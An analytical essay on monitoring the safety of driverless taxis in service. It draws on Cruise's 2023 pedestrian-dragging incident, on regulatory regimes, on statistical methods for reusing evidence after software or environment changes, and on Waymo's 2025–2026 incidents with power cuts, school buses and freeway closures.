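The day after the crash, engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The Cruise inquiry found that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it. They judged that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall driving and safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case".

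He was right that it was rare, but the record could not show that it was rare enough. Five million miles of driving provide little evidence about a danger that might arise once in ten million. They also provide no evidence that pulling over is safe with a person under the car, and the crash had just shown that it wasn't. A rule agreed beforehand, such as stopping the fleet if any car moves with a person trapped underneath, would have made this argument harder to make.

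Cruise stopped driverless operation in California on 24 October, when the DMV suspended its permits, and everywhere else two days later. If the fleet drove a million miles in the three weeks between the collision and the suspension, the chance of another such collision was between 1% and 10% by Cruise's estimate, which it did not yet have when it decided to continue. Instead of grounding the fleet or changing nothing, Cruise could have tried to make the cars stay still after every collision. By 2 November it had put a software fix into its supervised test cars.

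### Who knew, and who could stop the cars

Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as minor, based on a description from the remote staff, and took two hours to upgrade it. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. The complete 45-second video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the system notified nobody until 6:28. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from technical data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and he posted this at 3:45 in a chat channel with 77 employees. Senior executives learned of the movement at about 6:25, nine hours after the crash.

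By then, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but Cruise did not explain it to the agencies that could act on it. Its staff planned to play the full video to officials and let it "speak for itself". At the meeting with NHTSA, the internet connection faltered. At least two participants said the presenter also paused the video after the impact, began answering questions and never resumed it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

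The written reports were worse. NHTSA's rules required them to describe events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and a senior lawyer and the communications director approved it without adding the missing fact. In the ten-day update, Cruise stated that there was nothing new. It included the dragging only in its next report, a month after the crash and at GM's urging.

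The DMV and Cruise still disagree about what the DMV saw. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. Most Cruise participants remembered playing the full video, though with connection problems, and a forensic search of the presenter's computer did not resolve the disagreement. Nobody disputes that Cruise failed to describe the dragging to the DMV in words. A CPUC (2023) staff member declared that a Cruise employee had told him by telephone that the car stopped at once and contacted remote assistance, without mentioning the second movement or the dragging.

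San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise, but they had no power over robotaxi operations. The DMV had that power but lacked the information. Cruise's executives had the information and could have stopped the cars, but chose to keep them running. Monitoring supports a safety argument only if its results reach someone who is able and willing to stop the cars. In this case, neither the company nor its regulator could be relied on to respond.

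The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. They also reported that after the DMV meeting, employees had heard colleagues express relief that the officials hadn't noticed the dragging. Intent matters for blame, but it doesn't change the length of the delay. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October and suspended the permits 11 days later. If it had known about the dragging on 3 October and taken the same time to decide, it would have acted ten days earlier.

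The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the cars were not safe for public operation and because the company had misrepresented safety information. Koopman thinks the agency was arguably reacting more to the misrepresentation. An honest account might therefore have led to a restriction that let Cruise keep operating, which gives companies a practical reason to report bad news quickly.

The financial penalty was small. Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000 and additional reports on collisions and minimal risk conditions, according to a CPUC (2024) ruling. Claims Journal (2024) reported the final amount as $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. The loss of trust did Cruise far more harm. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed 24% of its workforce. The offer of new reports addressed the failed assumption, since regular data on minimal risk conditions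 would let officials ask how often the cars moved after a collision and whether each movement was safe.

### Rules that require monitoring

California could act quickly because companies need its permits to operate driverless cars. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the agency can suspend a permit immediately if there is an unreasonable risk to the public, and that a suspension has no set length. Other authorities have built monitoring into their rules in different ways.

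The American federal government does not approve a driverless car's design before it enters service, so NHTSA depends on what it learns afterwards. Its crash-reporting order, which Cruise reported under, binds only companies that NHTSA has served with it. The order requires basic information, enough to identify crashes that deserve a closer look. A company must report within five days if a crash kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. It reports less severe crashes monthly. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day.

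The longer deadline gives a company time to get the facts right, but it also allows more driving before the regulator learns of a fault. The extra time would have made little difference to Cruise, whose staff understood what had happened within seven hours. NHTSA also no longer requires updates at fixed intervals when a company has no new information. A scheduled update of this kind gave Cruise a second chance to correct its report, but Cruise did not do so.

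The United Nations went further on 24 June 2026, when its vehicle regulation forum adopted Regulation No. 185, which covers cars that drive without human supervision. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation's main elements as a safety case, an audited safety management system, credible testing, and continuous monitoring and reporting in service. At a March session recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative stressed how much the drafts rely on the safety case and monitoring.

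A UN regulation takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the participating countries, so this one was not yet in force in early December 2026. It would not bind a company like Cruise in California, because the United States does not take part in the UN's system of vehicle approvals. The forum also adopted a parallel technical regulation that the United States could write into its own law.

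The European Union has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since September 2022, in Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Approval depends partly on the manufacturer's safety management, including how it monitors vehicles in service.

Britain has created strong powers but has not finished the rules for using them. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, with a separate procedure for urgent cases. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* records that the part on permits for passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. Full implementation is due in 2027, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. A government consultation on data collection and incident investigation closed in March 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the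 UK's Self-Driving Regime* notes that the government had not yet published a response.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What companies report, and how fast | What the authority may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | In force; last amended in 2025 | Serious crashes within five days, others monthly | Investigate and require a recall |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted, not yet in force | Performance in service, through continuous monitoring and reporting | Withdraw approval |
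| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Safety-critical events promptly, events that need a remedy within a month, and a yearly report | Demand corrections, restrict the vehicles or withdraw approval |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Partly in force; full implementation due in 2027 | Detailed duties and deadlines still to come | Vary, suspend or withdraw authorisation, urgently if necessary; impose civil sanctions |

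None of these rules clearly requires a company to monitor each important assumption in its safety case. The American order doesn't require a safety case. Under that order, NHTSA would have learned of Cruise's fault only after a car had hit someone, and only if the report was complete.

The UN regulation comes closest because it makes both a safety case and monitoring conditions of the same approval. But the monitoring duty, as UN News (2026) describes it, is meant to let authorities assess how the vehicles perform in the real world. A company could collect statistics on crashes, hard braking and system faults for this purpose without checking whether its cars correctly judge where something has hit them. An approval authority could prevent this by asking for a list of the assumptions the safety case depends on, with an indicator, a threshold and an agreed response for each. This request could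 still be added to the guidance, because in May 2026 the experts drafting it listed the practical implementation of in-service monitoring among their unfinished work, in a document catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

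## New season, new city, new software: when earlier evidence still counts

Engineers set an indicator's threshold for one version of a car in one set of conditions. If a company finishes a winter pilot and wants to continue in summer, in another city or with new software, it has to decide how much of the pilot's record still counts.

The strictest policy is to discard the operating record after any change. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this could reasonably be called too harsh, since a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. Under this policy, a robotaxi company that updates its software monthly would have to start collecting evidence again every month.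 It would also have a reason to postpone a safety fix, because the fix would make its earlier evidence unusable.

The opposite policy is to keep all the earlier evidence, as the builders of Ariane 5 did with their navigation system's record. This amounts to being certain that the change did no harm. Engineers would credit an update they finished yesterday with millions of miles driven on earlier versions.

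Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) observe in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* that current methods don't show how much evidence from before a change should count, so assessors may ignore it or overrate it. They found that this earlier evidence helps most while there is little experience after the change, which is when the company has to decide whether to go ahead.

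### From winter to summer

In August 2026, three researchers at the University of Warwick proposed a middle way in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. Their example is a car that moves from winter to summer in the same city, with the same software. They count its operation in scenarios, which are short traffic sequences such as a turn across a junction. X_A is the unknown probability that the car fails in a random winter scenario, and X_B is the same probability for summer. The assessor makes three statements:

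- Winter target: X_A is at most ε, with confidence θ.
- Summer target: X_B is at most ε, also with confidence θ.
- No worse: X_B is at most X_A, with confidence φ.

Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case reasoning behind the confidence horizon, then gives the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety consistent with these statements.

In the example, ε is 1 in 10,000, θ is 80% and φ is 90%. The company wants to claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, and it has completed 200 of them without a failure. According to the paper, confidence in the claim is 0.844 without winter evidence and rises to about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

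The gain levels off because winter driving can only show that the car is safe in winter, so the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse remains. The table shows this for one set of beliefs that satisfies all three statements.

| Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Probability at the start | After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 85% |
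| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 4% |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 11% |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% |

The clean winter record makes it much less likely that the car is unsafe in both seasons, but slightly more likely that it is perfect in winter and unsafe in summer.

These beliefs give 84.7% confidence in the summer claim, but the paper presents 89.9% as a guaranteed minimum and omits the proof. Salako and colleagues' formula for the same three statements gives 82.7% without the winter evidence and 84.7% with it, so the published figures look too high. A company should use the lower figures until someone explains the difference. By either calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence less than 200 summer ones would.

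### Where the 90% comes from

The confidence that summer is no worse needs its own evidence. In the example, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse (rain or poor visibility, for instance), compared with 9% in summer. This supports the claim only if the car copes equally well with each kind of scenario in both seasons.

Suppose the car fails in 1 in 1,000 adverse scenarios and 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate is about 1.5 in 10,000 in winter and 1.0 in 10,000 in summer. But if low sun and extra cyclists raise the failure rate in ordinary summer scenarios to 1 in 10,000, the summer total becomes 1.8 in 10,000, which makes summer more dangerous than winter even though it has fewer adverse scenarios.

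The Warwick researchers plan to base φ on a measure from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, which was designed to check whether test scenarios match real conditions. It divides conditions into categories and adds up the differences between their shares:

D = ½ × Σ |share in one set − share in the other|

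With only two categories, adverse and ordinary, the distance between winter and summer is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. Real conditions have many more categories. Five features with two values each, such as day or night and highway or urban road, already make 32. Some categories will have few observations, so the method gives a range for D instead of a single number. A wide range means the company needs to collect more data.

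However, the distance is the same in both directions, so it is also 0.05 for a car that moves from summer to winter, where "no worse" would be much harder to defend. An assessor who uses the distance to choose φ still has to show that the differences favour the new conditions.

### What an update can inherit

The same mathematics applies to a software update, with the old version replacing winter and the new one replacing summer. Salako and colleagues use the familiar case of a developer that is 90% confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe. They round the human rate to one fatal event per 100 million miles, which raises the fatality-free distance needed from 69 million miles to about 76 million.

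Suppose the developer releases an update after the old version has driven those 76 million miles. The table applies their formula to different levels of confidence that the update is no worse.

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Fatality-free miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 12 million |
| 95% | 51 million |
| Old miles not counted | 76 million |

A 5% doubt about the update thus cancels about two thirds of the benefit of the old record. At 95% confidence, a longer old record helps up to about 460 million miles, and the new version still needs 17 million miles of its own. Past that length, more clean miles with the old version lower confidence in the new one.

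This strange result comes from the same gap as in the winter example. The assessor's statements don't rule out that the new version is inadequate precisely when the old one is extremely good. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief. They suggest treating it as a sign that the assessor may have left out relevant knowledge.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, add what is missing. Their condition, "unconditional improvement", is that the new version is no worse with probability φ, whatever the old version's true failure rate. Clean operation of the old version then never lowers confidence in the new one. As the old record grows, the guaranteed confidence approaches

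φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where n is the amount of clean operation since the change and p is the failure rate in the claim. On the first day n is zero, so the limit is simply φ. However long the old version has run, the record can't guarantee more confidence in the update than the company has that the update did no harm.

Not every improvement meets this condition. An independent safety monitor that can stop the car meets it most clearly, because the car should then fail only in situations where it would have failed before. Repairing a known defect is also a good basis, though repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Rebuilding a component with better methods is a weaker basis, because such methods produce safer components only on average. The new component may be an unlucky exception, or the old one may have been unusually good. An update that makes the ride smoother or faster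 gives no reason to expect more safety.

Better driving software can make the whole car less safe. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a simulated car's driving software in stages and paired each stage with the same lidar-based emergency braking. In normal traffic, the software's own crash rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre between two of the stages. The emergency braking prevented 76% of the earlier version's crashes but only 57% of the later version's, so the complete car's crash rate rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre.

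With twice as many vehicles on the road, the later version caused 26% fewer crashes by itself but 18% more with the emergency braking. An engineer who reused the old figure for the braking would have underestimated the crash rate by an average of 39% across four traffic levels. The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, so these results are weak evidence of how large or common the effect is in real cars, but they do show that a company can't assume it won't occur.

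Before an update inherits evidence, the company therefore has to argue four points:

1. The whole car is no worse, including its monitors and backups, and not just the component that changed.
2. This holds however safe or unsafe the old version was.
3. Similar changes have rarely done harm, according to records good enough to reveal it.
4. The conditions of use are the same, or a separate argument covers the difference.

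The third point is demanding because a company needs 59 comparable updates in a row without a harmful one to show with 95% confidence that at most one update in 20 does harm. Doubt also accumulates, so a company that is 95% confident in each of ten successive updates can, in the worst case, be only 50% confident that the tenth version is no worse than the original. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave the general problem of combining experience across many changes to future work.

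### Logs that can be reused

A company can carry over only the evidence it recorded, and the type of a failure can be an important part of that evidence. Salako and Muhammad, whose safety monitor can either miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily, found that the type affects the calculation only once a failure has occurred. In one of their examples, the monitor fails for the first time after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and has evidence of the lowest possible rate for each type, needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who ignores the type would calculate that about a thousandth as many are enough.

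If the old logs don't record the type of each failure, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest result. For example, two failures could be two missed dangers, two unnecessary interventions or one of each. This keeps the conclusion cautious, but the company may get much less credit than it would have with better logs.

Salako and Muhammad recommend assessing each narrow set of conditions separately, for example one software version at junctions with traffic lights, by day, on dry roads, at 10 to 15 metres per second. Their results apply only between significant updates or changes of environment. A company that labels its records with these conditions during the pilot can later decide which records are relevant to the new city, whereas one that stores only a fleet total has to accept or reject all of the evidence.

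*CUBICS* uses such labels to keep a separate performance estimate for each situation. Its researchers tested a standard object detector on a public collection of road images. The detector found 65% of the people in all the images, including many who were distant or partly hidden, and also 65% in clear daylight. The overall figure doesn't show how poorly the detector performed in fog at dawn or dusk, or how little data there was for those conditions. The detector found only 5 of 22 people in such fog, for which the method gives an estimate of 25% with high uncertainty.

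This matters when a car moves to another city, because the overall figure depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose clear daylight and fog at dawn or dusk were the only two situations. If fog accounted for 1% of encounters in the pilot and 20% in the new city, the expected detection rate would fall from about 65% to 57% with the same detector. A company with a separate estimate for each situation can calculate this before it moves, but it still has to check that fog in the new city is like fog in the old one.

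The car cannot always identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to fog and 20% to clear weather, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 in clear weather. Mislabelled images can make a difficult situation look safer. When the researchers deliberately assigned some clear-weather results to fog, the estimate for fog rose visibly because there were so few genuine fog results to outweigh them.

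The number of situations also grows quickly as features are added. Ten features with three values each make 59,049 combinations, and most would have hardly any data. CUBICS also never discounts old observations. If the old software detected 9,900 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new version detects only 900 of the next 1,000, the combined rate is still 98%. The version records that UL 4600 requires would reveal the drop.

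### One indicator from pilot to production

Suppose a company ran its pilot in a dry city and counted late detections, meaning pedestrians whom the car first detected less than 20 metres ahead. Its safety case allows one collision per 10 million encounters with pedestrians. The engineers estimated that one late detection in 5,000 leads to a collision, so they set the threshold at 5 late detections per 10,000 encounters. Production will take place in a rainier city with faster roads, a new lidar and updated software. With invented figures, and taking each change separately, the engineers have four things to check:

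1. **Same measurement.** The new lidar may record late detections that the old one missed. The engineers fit both to a few cars and compare them on the same encounters. If the old lidar records 4 per 10,000 and the new one 6, the rise comes from better recording, and the engineers have to recalculate the threshold.
2. **Same meaning.** The updated software may count people behind railings as encounters. If this doubles the number of encounters without adding late detections, the rate halves and the car looks twice as good. The engineers recalculate both rates from the raw logs with one definition.
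3. **Same threshold.** The car has 2 late detections per 10,000 encounters in dry weather and 12 in rain. With rain in 10% of encounters, the pilot's average was 3. With rain in 40%, the new city's average is 6, which is above the threshold although the car hasn't changed. Raising the threshold would be wrong, because the additional risk is real. The company should make the car drive more cautiously in rain, and add separate thresholds for wet and dry weather to detect any change in the car itself.
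4. **Same link to harm.** With a half-second delay and firm braking, a car stops in about 15 metres from 25 mph and about 32 metres from 40 mph. A detection at 20 metres that was harmless in the pilot may therefore mean a collision on the faster roads. The engineers should define "late" by the car's stopping distance. They should also test the emergency braking again with the new software, since it may now prevent a smaller share of collisions.

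If the engineers can't correct a mismatch, they have a new indicator with no track record. Any provisional assumption that depends on it should go back to pilot conditions, with few cars and limited exposure, until the company has enough data to set a new threshold.

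## Waymo at production scale: assumptions that depend on fleet size

Some assumptions can fail because a fleet grows, even if the cars, software and city stay the same. A company with 20 cars can promise that a person will answer within seconds when a car requests help. With 1,000 cars in one city, whether it can keep that promise depends on how many request help at once.

Waymo runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its recalls of November 2026 each covered 4,488 cars, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas.

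### How Waymo approves a release

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's approach to its safety case, which covers the whole ride service, including dispatching, roadside crews and the remote staff who respond to queries from the cars. Before a release, Waymo predicts how safe the cars will be from simulation, testing and experience with earlier releases. After the release, it checks the prediction through monitoring, and its confidence grows with mileage. Waymo expected to need years to reach high confidence in lagging indicators.

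*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. One compares predicted collision rates with those of human drivers, and another covers compliance with traffic rules. The "impeded progress" criterion covers cars that stop or get stranded where they shouldn't. The last criterion, "field safety", requires continuous monitoring during operation and allows Waymo to suspend all or part of the service.

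Each criterion has an owner who reports on it. A committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Waymo does not combine the twelve results into one number, because it considers a complete calculation of the risk impossible at present. It sets the targets before each evaluation, so they are harder to adjust to fit a disappointing result. It has not published the targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

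The Safety Board also decides how a release reaches the public. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to the fleet in phases, and limit the total mileage and each city's share of it. A mileage limit caps exposure to new faults. If a new fault causes a serious crash once per 10 million miles on average, a fleet that stops for review after one million miles has about a 10% chance of having had such a crash.

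A mileage limit doesn't help with dangers that depend on many cars being in the same place. A fleet can be well within its limit and still have 300 cars in one district when the traffic lights go out.

### What 220 million miles can show

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) compares the company's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas and reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any injury. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so Waymo can't improve its figures by blaming other drivers.

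The 94% figure is based on very few crashes. Earlier in 2026, when the reduction was 92%, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days while driving 4 million miles a week. This implies that human drivers would have had roughly 52 such crashes over 220 million miles, and Waymo about three. With so few crashes, random variation alone gives the reduction a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 99%. The data therefore strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

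Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show whether its cars have fewer of them per mile than human drivers. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, cars no safer than average would have a 9% chance of matching that record. At its current pace, Waymo will pass 275 million miles in the summer of 2026. That would be enough for 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate than average, but only if they had been involved in no deaths. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles.

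The comparison also has limits that more miles won't remove. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, so the figures can't establish how safe its cars are on freeways. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found a lower crash rate, but it points out that companies have to report crashes and not mileage, which Waymo supplies voluntarily. The miles also come from many software versions, so applying the record to the current version requires a separate argument.

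Most importantly for a safety case, federal crash data rarely include failures that don't end in a crash. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) gives the example of a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

A growing company can also have more crashes while its crash rate falls. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. The rate matters more for judging the cars, but the city's emergency services have to deal with all the crashes.

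### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened during the power cut. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and their requests arrived in a concentrated spike. A backlog built up, and some answers came so late that the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the power cut. It did not publish the number of requests, the size of the remote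 staff or the waiting times.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But they depended on the aggressive assumption that staff would always have time to answer.

On an ordinary day, cars ask remote staff for help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a blocked lane. As a fleet grows, the total number of requests becomes steadier relative to its size because busy and quiet moments average out. If 1,000 cars make an average of 200 independent requests an hour, the hourly number typically varies by only about 14. A large fleet can therefore manage with fewer remote staff per car. This reasoning fails in a power cut, when hundreds of cars may need help at the same time for the same reason. A power cut also affects several cars at once in a pilot, but the staff can handle a few extra requests, so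 nobody notices that the requests aren't independent.

This example uses invented numbers. Each car normally asks for help once every five hours, and an answer takes one minute. During the power cut, 30% of the cars are in the dark area, and each of these asks once every half hour of driving.

| | Pilot | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the city | 20 | 1,000 |
| Remote staff on duty | 1 | 8 |
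| Answers they can give per hour | 60 | 480 |
| Requests per hour on a normal day | 4 | 200 |
| Requests per hour when the power fails | 15 | 740 |

The pilot has spare capacity even in the power cut, because a company can't put less than one person on duty. The production team also looks well staffed on a normal day, when only about 2% of requests would have to wait, according to the standard formula for call centres.

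When the power fails, the production fleet makes 260 more requests per hour than its staff can answer. The queue grows until so many cars are stuck that fewer new requests come in. At that point about 170 cars are waiting, each for more than 20 minutes. Roughly a quarter of them are in parts of the city where the lights still work, but they also have to wait because the same staff answer their requests. Thirteen people on duty would have been enough to keep up.

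Stopped robotaxis can also make the jam worse by blocking others. Smith noticed that some were doing this, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He suggested that this is difficult if a company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

An indicator based on average waiting time would have given no warning. A better one would compare staff capacity with the number of cars that could need help for the same reason within an hour. A company can estimate that number before a power cut from its fleet's usual locations. CleanTechnica's *Safety audit of Waymo comes to some surprising findings not* (2025) reports that a month earlier the inspection company TÜV SÜD had confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's best practice, but good training and procedures don't guarantee enough staff for a citywide emergency.

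During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over, then returned them to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the load on staff, but safety will depend more on the software being right without a human check. If all 7,000 crossings were safe, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was at most about 1 in 2,300. But staff had confirmed some of the crossings, and all were in one city on one day.

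### School buses and a fix that did not end the violations

Remote staff can also give quick but wrong answers. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents in Austin since the start of the school year.

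Waymo had already traced some of the earlier incidents to a software release of 20 August 2025, and gave the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. The release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

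The dates below come from this filing, NHTSA's investigation records and news reports by CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025), Education Week (2026) and Talk1370 (*NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring picks up the first known case |
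| October 2025 | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause; NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix ahead of schedule |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix in all 3,067 affected cars |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving while children get on and off buses; Waymo refuses |
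| 1 December 2025 | Austin's count reaches 20 citations for the school year |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
| 19 December 2025 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin as a child prepares to cross |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more cases in Austin, including the one with the wrong remote answer |
| 25 March 2026 | Another case in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA begins reviewing whether the recall worked |

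Monitoring worked well at first, and Waymo noticed the rise and found a cause within weeks, before any collision. It helped that the fleet was large. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the fleet drives about 2 million miles a week, or about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the update. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. At the same rate, a pilot fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 km a day would have had a 59% chance of getting no citations in those eight weeks.

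The response was less successful. NHTSA found that most of the incidents reported during its investigation happened after 17 November, when every car had the fix. The update may well have removed the fault it targeted, but the safety claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses can fail for other reasons, such as a wrong answer from remote staff. Ratiu and colleagues proposed a monitor that checks whether violations continue after a fix.

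A company should therefore consider a violation resolved only when it has evidence that the claim is true again. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses per school day, and its safety case allows one violation per 10,000 encounters. After a fix, the company would need about 30,000 encounters (30 school days) without a violation to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. Until then, it could keep its cars away from school buses at the busiest times, much as Austin's school district asked.

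When CBS News asked about NHTSA's investigation, Waymo pointed to its safety record, which it said included twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. In the recall filing, it also stressed that the fault had caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Human drivers are not a high standard for stopping at school buses. Education Week cites an estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident.

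These are good reasons to think that the immediate danger was small. Keeping the cars off the road would also have pushed some passengers into cars with human drivers. But a low injury rate doesn't show that the cars obey the law around school buses. Favarò and colleagues themselves argue that a company needs evidence about individual situations as well as overall statistics. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the problem.

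Waymo says it has since improved. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) includes the company's statement that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although the period included the summer holidays and not every violation leads to a citation. The cameras on Austin's school buses are particularly useful because they don't depend on Waymo's software. If that software wrongly classifies a bus's signals as inactive, the car may record nothing unusual as it drives past.

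### The freeway closures of 2026

A problem with freeway construction zones shows even more clearly how a shared fault affects a large fleet. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and the same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a fix.

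The restriction didn't cover the San Francisco Bay Area, where seven cars entered lanes under construction on 18 May. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to the freeways in July.

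Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could drive on freeways, but three days later three more cars entered a construction area. Tiền Phong gives these counts from Waymo's filing. On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused freeway service in its other markets. It filed a recall on 19 November, before it had a permanent fix.

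Waymo restricted its cars in Phoenix, but its cars in San Francisco ran software with the same weakness. Limiting the restriction to Phoenix would have made sense if the cause had been local, such as unusual signs. When a fault may lie in the software, a company needs positive evidence that other cities are safe before it leaves them out of a restriction.

The incidents also came in clusters. From 11 April to 18 May, 13 cars entered closures, an average of about one every three days. If the entries had been independent, the chance of seven on any given day would have been less than one in ten million. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same kind of closure. Three cars drove into a single construction zone on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026).

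Thirteen clustered incidents provide less information than 13 independent ones would. Clustering also makes a very fast response worthwhile. If the first car to enter a closure automatically triggered a fleet-wide ban on that stretch of road, the cars behind it would be protected even before anyone understood the fault.

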